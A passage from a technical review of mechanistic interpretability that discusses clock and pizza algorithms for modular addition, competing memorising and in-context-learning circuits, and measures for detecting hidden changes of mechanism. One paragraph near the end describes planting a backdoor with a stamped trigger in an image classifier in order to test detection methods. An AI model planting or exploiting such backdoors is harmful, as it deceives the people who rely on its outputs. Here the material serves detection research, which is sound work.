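where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 0 the network simply adds its inputs together, and at α = 1 it is an ordinary transformer. Each network trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 2. The published plot contains only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

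Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. The attention rate needed for the clock rose almost linearly with width. At a fixed intermediate attention rate, widening the network can therefore switch it from the clock to the pizza without affecting its accuracy.

It is less certain that the loss also stays practically the same, since Zhong and colleagues compare accuracy rather than loss across the boundary. The absolute difference is probably tiny. The network whose weights they traced had a cross-entropy of about 0.0000006 while running the pizza algorithm, so the clock algorithm could lower the loss by at most that much.

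An ordinary transformer has an attention rate of 1, and at that rate the networks in the sweep mostly learned clocks. Zhong and colleagues extended the trend by training ordinary transformers of width 1,024. After several tries they got a clear pizza, with gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and distance irrelevance of 0.16. This shows that a wide ordinary transformer can learn the pizza, but not that it usually does.

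"The Clock and the Pizza" explains the boundary between the two algorithms by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. Attention assigns each position a single number per head however wide the network is, while the linear layers output longer vectors as width grows. Extra width should therefore favour the pizza algorithm, which relies on the linear layers. No intervention tested this explanation. An experimenter could widen only the feed-forward layer, or add attention heads at a fixed width, and see whether the boundary moves in the predicted directions.

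The width effect may instead come from the learning rate. Zhong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every width, and under Adam-type optimisers, a fixed learning rate makes the features of wider networks change more per step. The effect might shrink or disappear if the learning rate were lowered as width increased.

The sweep also leaves open whether width changes which algorithm a network eventually settles on or only how long it takes to get there. In one ordinary transformer, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually gave way to the clock. If wider networks make this change more slowly, some of them may still have been moving toward the clock when training stopped. The strong weight decay counts against this explanation, because it shrank unused weights by 0.2% per epoch, which left ample time for an abandoned circuit to disappear. Training the networks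 near the boundary for longer would settle the question.

### What the plot leaves out

Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings close enough to circles to be plotted. In the rest, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used. Such networks also appeared at low attention rates. If the chance of being plotted varies with width, the plotted boundary could differ from the boundary among all networks.

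The low share contrasts with *Beyond Neural Collapse (2026)*, which calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including the work of Zhong and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from a strict filter, which requires each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to follow a single frequency almost perfectly. If two circles are about equally large, those directions can mix their frequencies, and the filter then rejects the network even though it contains circles.

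Zhong and colleagues fitted the boundary line by logistic regression after sorting runs into two groups, with cut-offs of 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. Elsewhere they give 0.4 as the typical dividing value for distance irrelevance. They suggest that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. If so, a network could change one circle at a time as it widens, and a line fitted across many runs would not show whether the change is abrupt in any single network.

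### Variation between seeds

Networks of the same size also differ from one another, so an effect of width is meaningful only if it is larger than these differences. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) measured this variation in networks that learned to combine two elements of a group. Modular addition is one such task. Another is to combine two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects by doing one after the other.

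The networks represent each element of a group as a matrix and multiply the matrices. A group has several basic sets of matrices that work for this, called irreducible representations. For modular addition, each representation consists of rotations at a single frequency.

Chughtai and colleagues found this general method in all the networks they analysed, which covered seven groups and two architectures with four seeds each. The representations a network used were much less predictable. Across 50 seeds on the reorderings of five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually the same two, but others learned different ones or more of them. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method, but the particular circuits and the order in which they form are partly arbitrary.

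They also found that, of two competing representations of the same dimension, the networks more often learned the one that performs worse for a given weight norm. Circuit efficiency therefore does not always decide which of two correct circuits a network learns, even under weight decay.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why different random seeds lead a network to use different frequencies. They prove for two-layer networks that frequencies compete within each hidden unit. The frequency whose random starting weights are largest and best aligned between the unit's input and output wins, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. A new seed changes the starting weights and therefore which frequencies win.

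Given these results, a claim about the effect of width must at least rule out variation between seeds. If a network of width 64 uses frequencies 5 and 11 and one of width 256 uses 3 and 17, the difference may come entirely from the seed. The choice between the clock and the pizza also varies from run to run near the boundary. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of circular networks use the clock at one width and 40% at another. For that difference to equal two standard errors, each width needs about 48 classified networks, or about 140 training runs if only a third pass the filter. Comparing one small network with one large one therefore cannot establish such a difference.

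### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, rather than fundamentally different algorithms.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for two moduli with no common factor determine the remainder for their product. For example, 7 × 13 = 91, and 40 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 5 when divided by 7 and 1 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 40 is in both sets.

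A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks approximate the procedure with frequencies instead of factors. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle. The group differs from one frequency to the next, and only the right answer scores highly on every frequency.

They prove that few frequencies are needed. With random frequencies and a modulus p of 59, their formula requires five frequencies for a 90% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's by more than a tenth of the largest possible logit. A modulus a hundred times larger requires nine. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

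Their main evidence concerns individual hidden units. In the first feed-forward layer of every architecture, the input to nearly every unit was close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. They replaced the real values with fitted waves of this kind, in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy survived in most of the training settings they tried. Narrow networks often had units that responded weakly to a further frequency, and this became rarer as width grew. By this description, wider networks come closer to the common pattern instead of departing from it.

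The argument about frequencies is less informative about the disputed difference between the algorithms, because it models the logits as a sum of terms cos w(a + b − c) and omits the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| that distinguishes the pizza algorithm. Its result therefore shows only what the two algorithms have in common.

### The geometry inside the two networks

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address this difference by grouping the hidden units by frequency and studying the shape that all input pairs form in each group. If each unit has equal phases for its two inputs, it responds only to the sum E_a + E_b, and the pairs fill a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the pairs form a torus (the surface of a ring), which here needs four dimensions. Neither case can produce the clock's thin circle of angle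 sums.

They then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a clock and the other as a pizza. In the groups they show, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in both networks, and the shape was the disc associated with the pizza. The network published as a clock also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. This is the most direct evidence against a clean division between clocks and pizzas, because it comes from a network that Zhong and colleagues had themselves classified as a clock.

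Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and measured the statistical distance between their distributions of phases. The distance between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention was only 0.02 to 0.03. Both were about 0.2 away from networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, and those networks formed a torus.

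The two attention types still differ on the same tests. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers, the two types overlapped but differed by 0.77, which they label a very strong difference. The types differed by 0.21 in distance irrelevance. Neither measure always separated the two types. In ordinary transformers, some first-layer units also responded to a + b, so attention had already done part of the multiplication.

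These observations fit a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention does some of the multiplying, the ReLU layer does the rest, and the proportion varies between networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues come close to this view in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, where they report that both architectures contain pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like interactions later. But they compare only attention rates of 0 and 1, so they do not retest how the boundary moves with width. Later work has not settled on one account, and Nguyen (2026) cites both accounts in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a study of modular multiplication.

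### When a switch counts as real

The dispute is partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* argues more generally that whether two networks share an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and that definitions that try to avoid choosing one fail.

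| Description | Does the change from clock to pizza count as a switch? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all input pairs | No |
| Combining waves of several frequencies | No |
| How confidence depends on a − b | Yes, to a degree that varies between networks |
| Whether attention or ReLU units do the multiplying | Yes, to a degree that varies between networks |

The choice of level can depend on what one wants to predict. Someone who wants to know whether a larger network still adds by combining waves can ignore the change. But someone who found that a narrow network needs its attention pattern to multiply would expect a wider one to fail when attention is replaced with a constant average, and a wide network that runs the pizza should remain mostly accurate. The two networks should also fail on different sums if rounding or pruning damages their weights, since the pizza has little margin on nearly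 opposite pairs. The experiment that kept one circle at a time already produced a difference of this kind.

A switch is real for a given purpose if the same intervention has different effects before and after the switch, and the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. The change from clock to pizza meets the first condition in the two example networks. The sweep suggests that width can cause the change, but nobody has yet applied such an intervention to networks trained from many seeds at each of several widths.

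## Interventions on competing circuits for in-context learning

Widening a network changes several things at once, so an experiment that alters only one of two competing circuits gives better evidence about what caused a change in outcome than a sweep over width. Researchers have run such experiments on in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its input to handle a task without changing its weights. For example, given "cat = chat, dog = chien, house =", a language model can infer that it should translate into French. A network can often get the same answers from information stored in its weights during training, so in-context learning also competes with memorisation.

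### Four ways to predict a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers of width 64 to predict sequences of up to 256 states. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A chain with ten states has a table of 100 transition probabilities. The researchers drew K random tables before training and reused them throughout, so a network could either store the K tables or estimate the right table from the sequence.

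A memorising circuit in this setting stores the training chains. It works on new sequences from those chains but fails on sequences from new chains, so a held-out test detects it only if the test includes new chains.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already found that transformers use four strategies on this task:

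| | From the frequency of each state | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict the states that are common in the sequence | Predict the states that have tended to follow the current one |
| Memorising | Find the stored chain with similar frequencies and use its table | Find the stored chain with similar transitions and use its table |

The pair-based generalising strategy estimates the probability that state t follows the current state s as

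(times t has followed s + 1) / (times s has occurred before + 10)

If s has occurred ten times and t followed it five times, the estimated probability that t comes next after s is 6/20, or 30%. A network that has recognised the chain can use the exact probability instead. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 chains, ideal pair-based memorising nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while ideal generalising needs about 10,000 to match it. In sequences of 256 states, memorising therefore gives the lower training loss if the network can store the tables.

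To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. After small adjustments, networks restricted to the important connections kept much of their performance.

The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence in both frequency-based circuits and attends to the previous state in both pair-based circuits. The pair-based generalising circuit is an induction head, in which the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. In the pair-based memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs into a single "task vector". The second feed-forward layer then uses this vector and the current state to retrieve a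 stored table. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network made its predictions from the other chain's table.

### The race near 94 chains

Every network first learned to predict from the frequency of each state. What followed depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Later course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises and never generalises to new chains |
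| About 94 to 7,000 | It abruptly forms an induction head, then gradually changes to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | It forms an induction head and, by extrapolation, keeps it |

The lower threshold is sharp. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains. All but a few either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

The researchers' explanation is that the two circuits race to form. Adding chains slows memorisation, while an induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. The researchers tested this explanation by separately changing how fast each circuit forms.

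One intervention slowed the generalising circuit by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. The threshold roughly doubled, although these networks were also trained ten times as long to allow for slower learning. Another intervention sped up memorising by giving the second feed-forward layer a learned label that identified the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold. In separate checks, each intervention changed the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other circuit.

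The first intervention is the cleaner test because it kept the architecture and what the network computes for a given set of weights the same. The network could therefore represent exactly the same functions as before, so a limit on capacity cannot explain the shift. The second intervention had the larger effect, but the labels make memorising easier as well as faster, because the network no longer has to work out which chain produced a sequence.

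### How an early lead can grow

Gibson and colleagues explain the sharpness of the threshold with a simple model of two circuits that share control of the output. Let A and B be the probabilities that the two circuits give to the correct next state, and let g be the weight on the first circuit:

P = g × A + (1 − g) × B

The loss is −log P. Gradient descent raises g when A is larger than B, and the gradient that reaches the second circuit is proportional to (1 − g)/P.

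Suppose A is 0.4 and B is 0.2. When g is 0.5, P is 0.3 and the factor (1 − g)/P is 1.67. When g rises to 0.9, P is 0.38 and the factor falls to 0.26. The second circuit then learns about six times more slowly, although the circuit itself has not changed. A small early lead can therefore grow until one circuit almost completely controls the output.

This argument assumes that g adjusts faster than the circuits do and that the circuits have separate weights. Gibson and colleagues offer it as an intuition, and their interventions test the race rather than the gating.

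The first circuit to form may also be replaced later. Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first, but the network later switches to memorising because memorising can reach a lower loss. Below about 94 chains, the circuit that forms first is also the one that can reach the lower loss. Which circuit forms first therefore determines whether the network goes through a generalising stage, but it doesn't determine which circuit the network uses after long training in either range. Song and Ye's forecasts for grokking have the same limitation.

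### The limit near 7,000 chains

The upper threshold is harder to observe, because a network that has not memorised its chains might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below the best that generalising can achieve. They fitted it with a law of roughly this form:

time ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2)

Ignoring a linear offset in the fit, a network with 6,000 chains would take 36 times as long to reach this point as one with 1,000. A second estimate comes from the share of chains that networks eventually memorised. This share began to fall at about 256 chains, and a straight line through the later values reaches zero near 5,000.

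The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations. A network that memorised ever more slowly, without reaching any limit, could look similar over the measured range. The second estimate also implies that many networks end up having memorised only some of the chains.

To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model with only the pair-based memorising circuit. An encoder processes each pair of neighbouring states, the model averages the results into a task vector, and a decoder makes a prediction from that vector and the current state. They looked for the number of chains at which this model stopped outperforming ideal generalising on its training chains.

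| Change to the small model | Effect on the number of chains it can memorise |
|---|---|
| Larger task vector | Roughly exponential growth, up to about 100 dimensions |
| Two hidden layers in the decoder instead of one | Increase from about 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Two hidden layers in the encoder instead of one | Almost none |

In a transformer, the task vector has to fit into the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. The residual stream's size is the network's width. If the full transformer behaves like the small model, a modest increase in width could greatly raise the number of chains it eventually memorises. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the decoder's ability to turn task vectors into transition probabilities, since recognising the chain seems comparatively easy.

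The small model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, and the small model's limit with one hidden layer was around 100 chains, far below 7,000. Each run also lasted at most 400,000 steps, so a circuit that needed longer to memorise the chains would be counted as unable to do so. This measure of capacity may therefore also depend on how fast a circuit learns.

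### A second circuit that generalises

The task vector can also support generalising. With 100 or more dimensions, it can hold the whole transition table of the current sequence. Gibson and colleagues trained the small model with a vector of this size on a very large number of chains. The model's loss approached that of ideal generalising on both old and new chains, even though it cannot form an induction head.

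The same result held in the full transformer when its second attention layer was forced to average uniformly, which prevents that layer from acting as an induction head. All four strategies, including pair-based generalising, appeared again once the width reached about 100.

Below a crossover width of about 100, a transformer needs an induction head to generalise well on this task, while a wider one can use either an induction head or a second circuit. Both circuits approach the same loss on old and new chains, so a switch from one to the other would be hard to detect from the loss. The experiment shows that a wide transformer can use the second circuit when the induction head is unavailable, but it does not show that widening an ordinary transformer causes the switch.

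### Transient in-context learning

Networks in the middle range of the chain task acquire in-context learning and then lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had described this loss on a different task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. (This is Aaditya Singh, not the Singh of the teacher-and-student experiments on grokking.) Their networks saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead recall it from its weights.

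The experimenters distinguished the two strategies by randomly reassigning labels at test time, a change that only in-context learning can handle. In a 12-layer transformer of width 64, accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. Neither the loss nor the training accuracy, which was perfect, showed the decline.

Moderate weight decay kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the experiments ran, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than recall. Applying weight decay to just the image encoder or the feed-forward layers also made in-context learning last longer, but applying it to just the attention layers did not. Earlier research had located stored facts in feed-forward layers, so this result fits the idea that recall displaces in-context learning.

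Singh and colleagues also varied model size and found that depth had no consistent effect, while wider networks reached higher in-context accuracy and lost it more slowly. To find out why, they trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. Extra width consistently improved recall but did not consistently improve in-context learning. They infer that when the data allowed both strategies, width helped by reducing competition for space in the residual stream. The evidence is indirect, and they ran only two seeds per setting.

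### Circuits that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the competing circuits in a similar task share a layer, whereas the gating argument assumes separate circuits. They used two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers and with only two labelled images in each input. After in-context learning faded, the networks used a hybrid strategy in which they recalled the final image's label but could output it only if it appeared somewhere in the input.

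To locate the change, the experimenters combined layers from different points in the same training run. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, behaviour stayed almost the same at every stage after the initial plateau. When they fixed the first layer at its state from a given time, behaviour stopped changing from then on. Both strategies therefore used the second layer, and the switch from in-context learning to the hybrid took place in the first, where attention heads stopped attending to the previous item and attended to their own position instead.

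When two competing circuits share a layer, training one can build part of the other, as well as reduce the gradient that reaches it. Networks struggled to learn from data that only in-context learning could solve, but learned quickly when their second layer came from the end of an ordinary training run. A second layer from a network that had learned only the hybrid strategy also helped, if it was taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier versions of the layer were not developed enough, and later ones had presumably become too specialised.

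Other runs support the idea that a head start matters. The experimenters first trained networks on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched them to data that in-context learning could also solve. In-context learning appeared temporarily if the switch came early, but never appeared if the hybrid had fully formed before the switch.

In-context learning persisted when the experimenters made one of the labelled images identical to the image in question. The network then no longer had to match two different drawings of the same character, so the hybrid strategy no longer achieved a lower loss than in-context learning. The same change preserved in-context learning in a 12-layer network. Even without the change, in-context learning faded much more slowly there than in the two-layer network, but the 12-layer network also had feed-forward layers and longer inputs, so the comparison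 does not isolate the effect of size. Singh and colleagues also trained a one-layer network in 2025. It learned the hybrid strategy as well as the two-layer network did but never acquired in-context learning, as expected if in-context learning needs an induction head, which spans two attention layers. Adding feed-forward layers to the two-layer network left the main trends similar.

### Width and the number of chains

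Park and colleagues varied network width from 32 to 256 on the Markov-chain task and gave every network the same amount of computation. The wider networks relied more on memorising. At width 256, pair-based generalising appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, 16 times the minimum at width 64.

When Park and colleagues stopped every network after 10,000 steps instead of after equal computation, larger networks seemed better at generalising. They attribute this to larger networks learning more in each step, so the small ones had not finished learning. With equal computation, larger networks get fewer steps. Parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network of width 256 gets about a sixteenth as many steps as one of width 64. Wide networks therefore have less time to return to memorising late in training, which makes their preference for it more striking.

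A wide network should be able to implement an induction head, so Park and colleagues conclude that wide networks start memorising sooner and that this prevents the induction head from taking over. Gibson and colleagues' interventions make this plausible, because speeding up memorising alone raised the threshold by a similar factor. Changing the task can also favour memorising. With two states per chain instead of ten, each table is much smaller, and Park and colleagues' networks almost never used pair-based generalising, even with 2,048 chains.

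These results conflict with the 2023 finding that width prolongs in-context learning. Gibson and colleagues' small model supports Park and colleagues' findings, because a wider task vector raises the upper limit on memorising. By the fitted law, a higher limit should shorten the time a network takes to memorise a given number of chains. Comparing networks at equal computation would not remove the conflict. If in-context learning declines more slowly per step in a wider network, it declines even more slowly per unit of computation, because each step takes more computation.

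The difference between the tasks may explain the differing results. Park and colleagues measured how many chains a network needs before in-context learning appears, whereas the image experiments measured how long it lasts. The network in the image experiments also had to recall 1,600 characters with a width of only 64, so its residual stream may have been crowded enough for extra room to matter more than faster memorising. Measuring how long induction heads persist at several widths on the chain task would test this.

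### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of strategy without referring to circuits, by treating a network's output as a weighted average of an ideal memorising predictor and an ideal generalising one. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is, much as in the free-energy comparison from singular learning theory. With three fitted constants, this model almost perfectly reproduced transformers' predictions on three tasks: linear regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from urns.

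Early in training, the generalising predictor has the advantage because it is simpler. As the network sees more data, the memorising predictor's lower loss matters more and eventually outweighs its greater complexity. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch to it. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and found that this delay grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

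Their maps of these transitions vary the number of tasks and the length of training but keep one feed-forward width for each task, so they do not show the effect of model size. Predicting that effect would require knowing how width changes the complexity of each strategy.

The race experiment is a problem for a strict version of this account. Cutting one gradient doubled the number of chains needed for generalising, even though it changed neither the loss nor the complexity of either ideal predictor. The account can explain this only if "complexity" includes how quickly a particular training procedure finds a solution. To explain an upper threshold, the account must also include a limit on what the network can store. Without that limit, memorising would still have the lower loss at any number of chains and would always take over eventually.

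### Where speed matters and where capacity does

The interventions most directly support the idea that learning speed determines which circuit the network uses near the lower threshold, which is about 94 chains at width 64 and rises to roughly 1,000 when memorising is made easier. Evidence for a capacity limit starts in the thousands of chains and is weaker, because it combines extrapolated training times with changes to a simplified model. No one has raised the upper threshold by enlarging part of the full transformer.

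At intermediate numbers of chains, the effect of width depends on when the networks are tested. With 512 chains, the thresholds that Park and colleagues found imply that a network of width 64 would learn to predict new chains and later lose the ability, while a network of width 256 would memorise without ever acquiring it. Testing both networks midway through training would show a large effect of width, but testing them after very long training might show two memorising networks and no effect.

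## Measurements that reveal a change of mechanism behind unchanged accuracy

When two circuits give the same answers, detecting a switch between them requires measuring the logits, activations or weights. A progress measure is one such measurement, which tracks how strongly a particular circuit is present. Nanda and colleagues designed the best-known pair of progress measures for the rotation algorithm in transformers trained on addition mod 113.

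### Restricted and excluded loss

Fourier analysis decomposes the logits into a sum of waves in a and b. The network in the main experiment relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The restricted loss is the loss computed from only the logits' constant term and their waves in a + b at these key frequencies. It is low when the rotation algorithm can give the right answers by itself.

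The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. A lookup table spreads over all frequencies, so deleting the five key ones barely affects it. A low excluded loss therefore suggests that the network can still answer its training pairs from memory. In the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, while removing them raised the loss above that of a uniform guess.

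The toy model of Varma and colleagues shows how to read the two curves together. Suppose the correct logit on every training pair is 12 throughout, divided between a memorising and a generalising circuit. On held-out pairs, the memorising circuit supports one wrong answer instead. If the filter separates the circuits perfectly, the losses are:

| Memorising logit | Generalising logit | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
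|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 1.88 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0007 | 1.88 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

By the second row, the restricted loss has fallen by more than half, although every held-out answer is still wrong. If both losses are low, the network contains two working circuits. If both are high, neither part works without the other, or the experimenter has chosen the wrong frequencies or algorithm.

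In the main run, the curves showed three phases of training. During memorisation, which lasted about 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, up to about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was changing how it answered its training pairs, but the ordinary losses on training and held-out data stayed flat for those roughly 8,000 epochs. During cleanup, up to about epoch 14,000, the total squared weight dropped sharply and the held-out loss finally fell.

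Training runs with four more seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation ended near epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times, and each network used its own set of three or four key frequencies. An experimenter therefore has to analyse each finished network before computing the curves for its training. Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and took the highest value. This method gives similar curves without a finished network, but still assumes that the network adds by combining waves.

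### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Counting the units that a network depends on requires no such assumption. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) did this for sparse parity. In this task, the input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to discover. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 examples.

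At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues ranked the units by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest number of top-ranked units that reproduced all the network's predictions. This number can be computed without held-out data. It fell by orders of magnitude just as held-out accuracy jumped, and ended at six units in three runs and eight in the other two.

The few units that ended up producing the network's predictions had weights of ordinary size until shortly before the jump in test accuracy. Their weights then grew quickly while those of the other units shrank. At the jump, these few units alone began to reproduce the full network's test predictions, and the predictions of the other units alone got worse. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one.

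The final number of units does not identify the algorithm. A direct construction for the parity of three numbers uses eight units, one for each combination of signs, and a smaller one uses six. Merrill and colleagues therefore suggest that the networks learned variants of these. Four units are also enough, but none of their networks learned that solution.

Comparing networks of different widths by this count doesn't require matching up their units, though all the networks here had the same width. A higher count in a wider network would not necessarily mean that it used a different algorithm, because under mean-field scaling, for example, a wider network can spread the same features over more units.

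### Features that change while the loss stays flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used two measurements to find out what was changing inside their mod-31 networks while held-out accuracy rose and the training loss stayed nearly flat.

One such measurement is the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. It is computed by averaging each unit's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then dividing the variation in these averages by the total variation. A value of 1 would mean that every unit responds only to the sum, but good networks can score far lower. In a network whose units square their inputs, even the largest-margin solution reaches only 0.4, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. In all 20 runs, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115 during the flat window.

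The other measurement is a refit, in which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan froze the hidden features, fitted a new output layer to the training pairs by regularised linear regression, and tested it on held-out pairs without installing it in the network. The refitted layer first scored 90% at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own output layers took until updates 9,631 to 11,665. The features could therefore support the rule at least 3,000 updates before the networks' answers showed it.

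To avoid choosing a flattering window afterwards, the experimenters used earlier runs to choose the settings and the window, fixed both, and only then drew new starting weights and new random splits of 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs. But the training loss in the window was about 1.5, compared with 3.43 for a uniform guess, so the networks' answers were correct but not confident. In most grokking experiments, the training loss plateaus at a far lower value. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that the same thing can happen at an arbitrarily low positive loss, but only from specially constructed starting weights.

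Networks with three, four and five hidden layers of width 256 met a criterion that required flat loss, changing features and rising held-out accuracy together in 40, 39 and 38 of 40 runs, respectively. At width 512, with the same settings, no run met it. When a measurement changes at a new width, the reason may therefore be only that the training settings no longer suit the network.

They also trained one-block transformers on addition mod 113. As the networks learned to generalise, their training loss rose by a median of 33%, even though they got every training pair right at every logged check. The rise depended on a slowly shrinking output scale. Without that shrinkage, the loss fell by 7% to 10%. The refit reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did, but it moved ahead of the network when the experimenters limited it to the eight strongest frequencies in the training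 data. A refit can therefore give the wrong order of events if it does not suit how the features are arranged.

### Why an unknown algorithm escapes

The restricted loss, the excluded loss and the Fourier fraction all require the experimenter to know roughly what the network will compute. If a network changed from the clock to the pizza while keeping the same frequencies, the filter for the restricted loss, which keeps only waves in a + b, would replace the pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, with its average, 2/π (about 0.64). The result would have exactly the form of a clock, only weaker. If the logits were large enough, the restricted loss would stay low, and the experimenter would conclude that nothing had changed.

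Zhong and colleagues designed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance with these two algorithms in mind. The measures can tell the two apart, but a third algorithm might give any values at all. The refit and the count of active units assume less about the algorithm, but they could stay the same if a network switched between two circuits that were similar in size and equally easy to read out. Three newer methods compare networks with each other, or test their parts, without needing a description of either algorithm.

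### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the functions that two networks compute on all possible inputs, including inputs that never occur in the task. Their method applies to multilinear networks, whose layers multiply linear functions of the input together instead of using ReLU or the usual form of attention. The output of such a network is a polynomial, so its coefficients describe the function completely. For two networks f and g, tensor similarity is

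similarity = E[f(x) · g(x)] / √( E[f(x) · f(x)] × E[g(x) · g(x)] )

where E is the average over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. An exact calculation from the weights gives these averages without any sampling. The similarity is 1 only when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

For example, one hidden unit can compute x₁x₂ directly. Two hidden units can compute the same thing as

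¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

These networks differ in width and in every weight, but their similarity is 1. The hidden width drops out of the calculation, so the method should work between networks of different widths, but all the published comparisons are between networks of the same size.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared training checkpoints of one network with 64 hidden units that learned addition mod 113. The similarities between checkpoints fell into three blocks, corresponding to the starting state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after held-out accuracy became perfect, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. The loss was still falling during that time, so the change was not completely hidden.

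In another test, the experimenters planted a backdoor in a network that reads house numbers by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them all "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. Each method's score was the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images scored only 0.09. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on stamped images scored 0.62, but this comparison requires knowing the trigger.

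Besides being restricted to multilinear networks, the method has two drawbacks for a width sweep. It is sensitive to details that vary with the seed. For example, the logits of two ideal clocks with no frequencies in common are uncorrelated, so their similarity would be zero even though both run the same algorithm. The method also counts coefficients that never affect the output on real inputs, such as the one for the product of the entries for a = 3 and a = 5, which are never both one. Two networks with a similarity of 1 compute the same function everywhere, but they could still do so in different steps.

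### Interpretive equivalence

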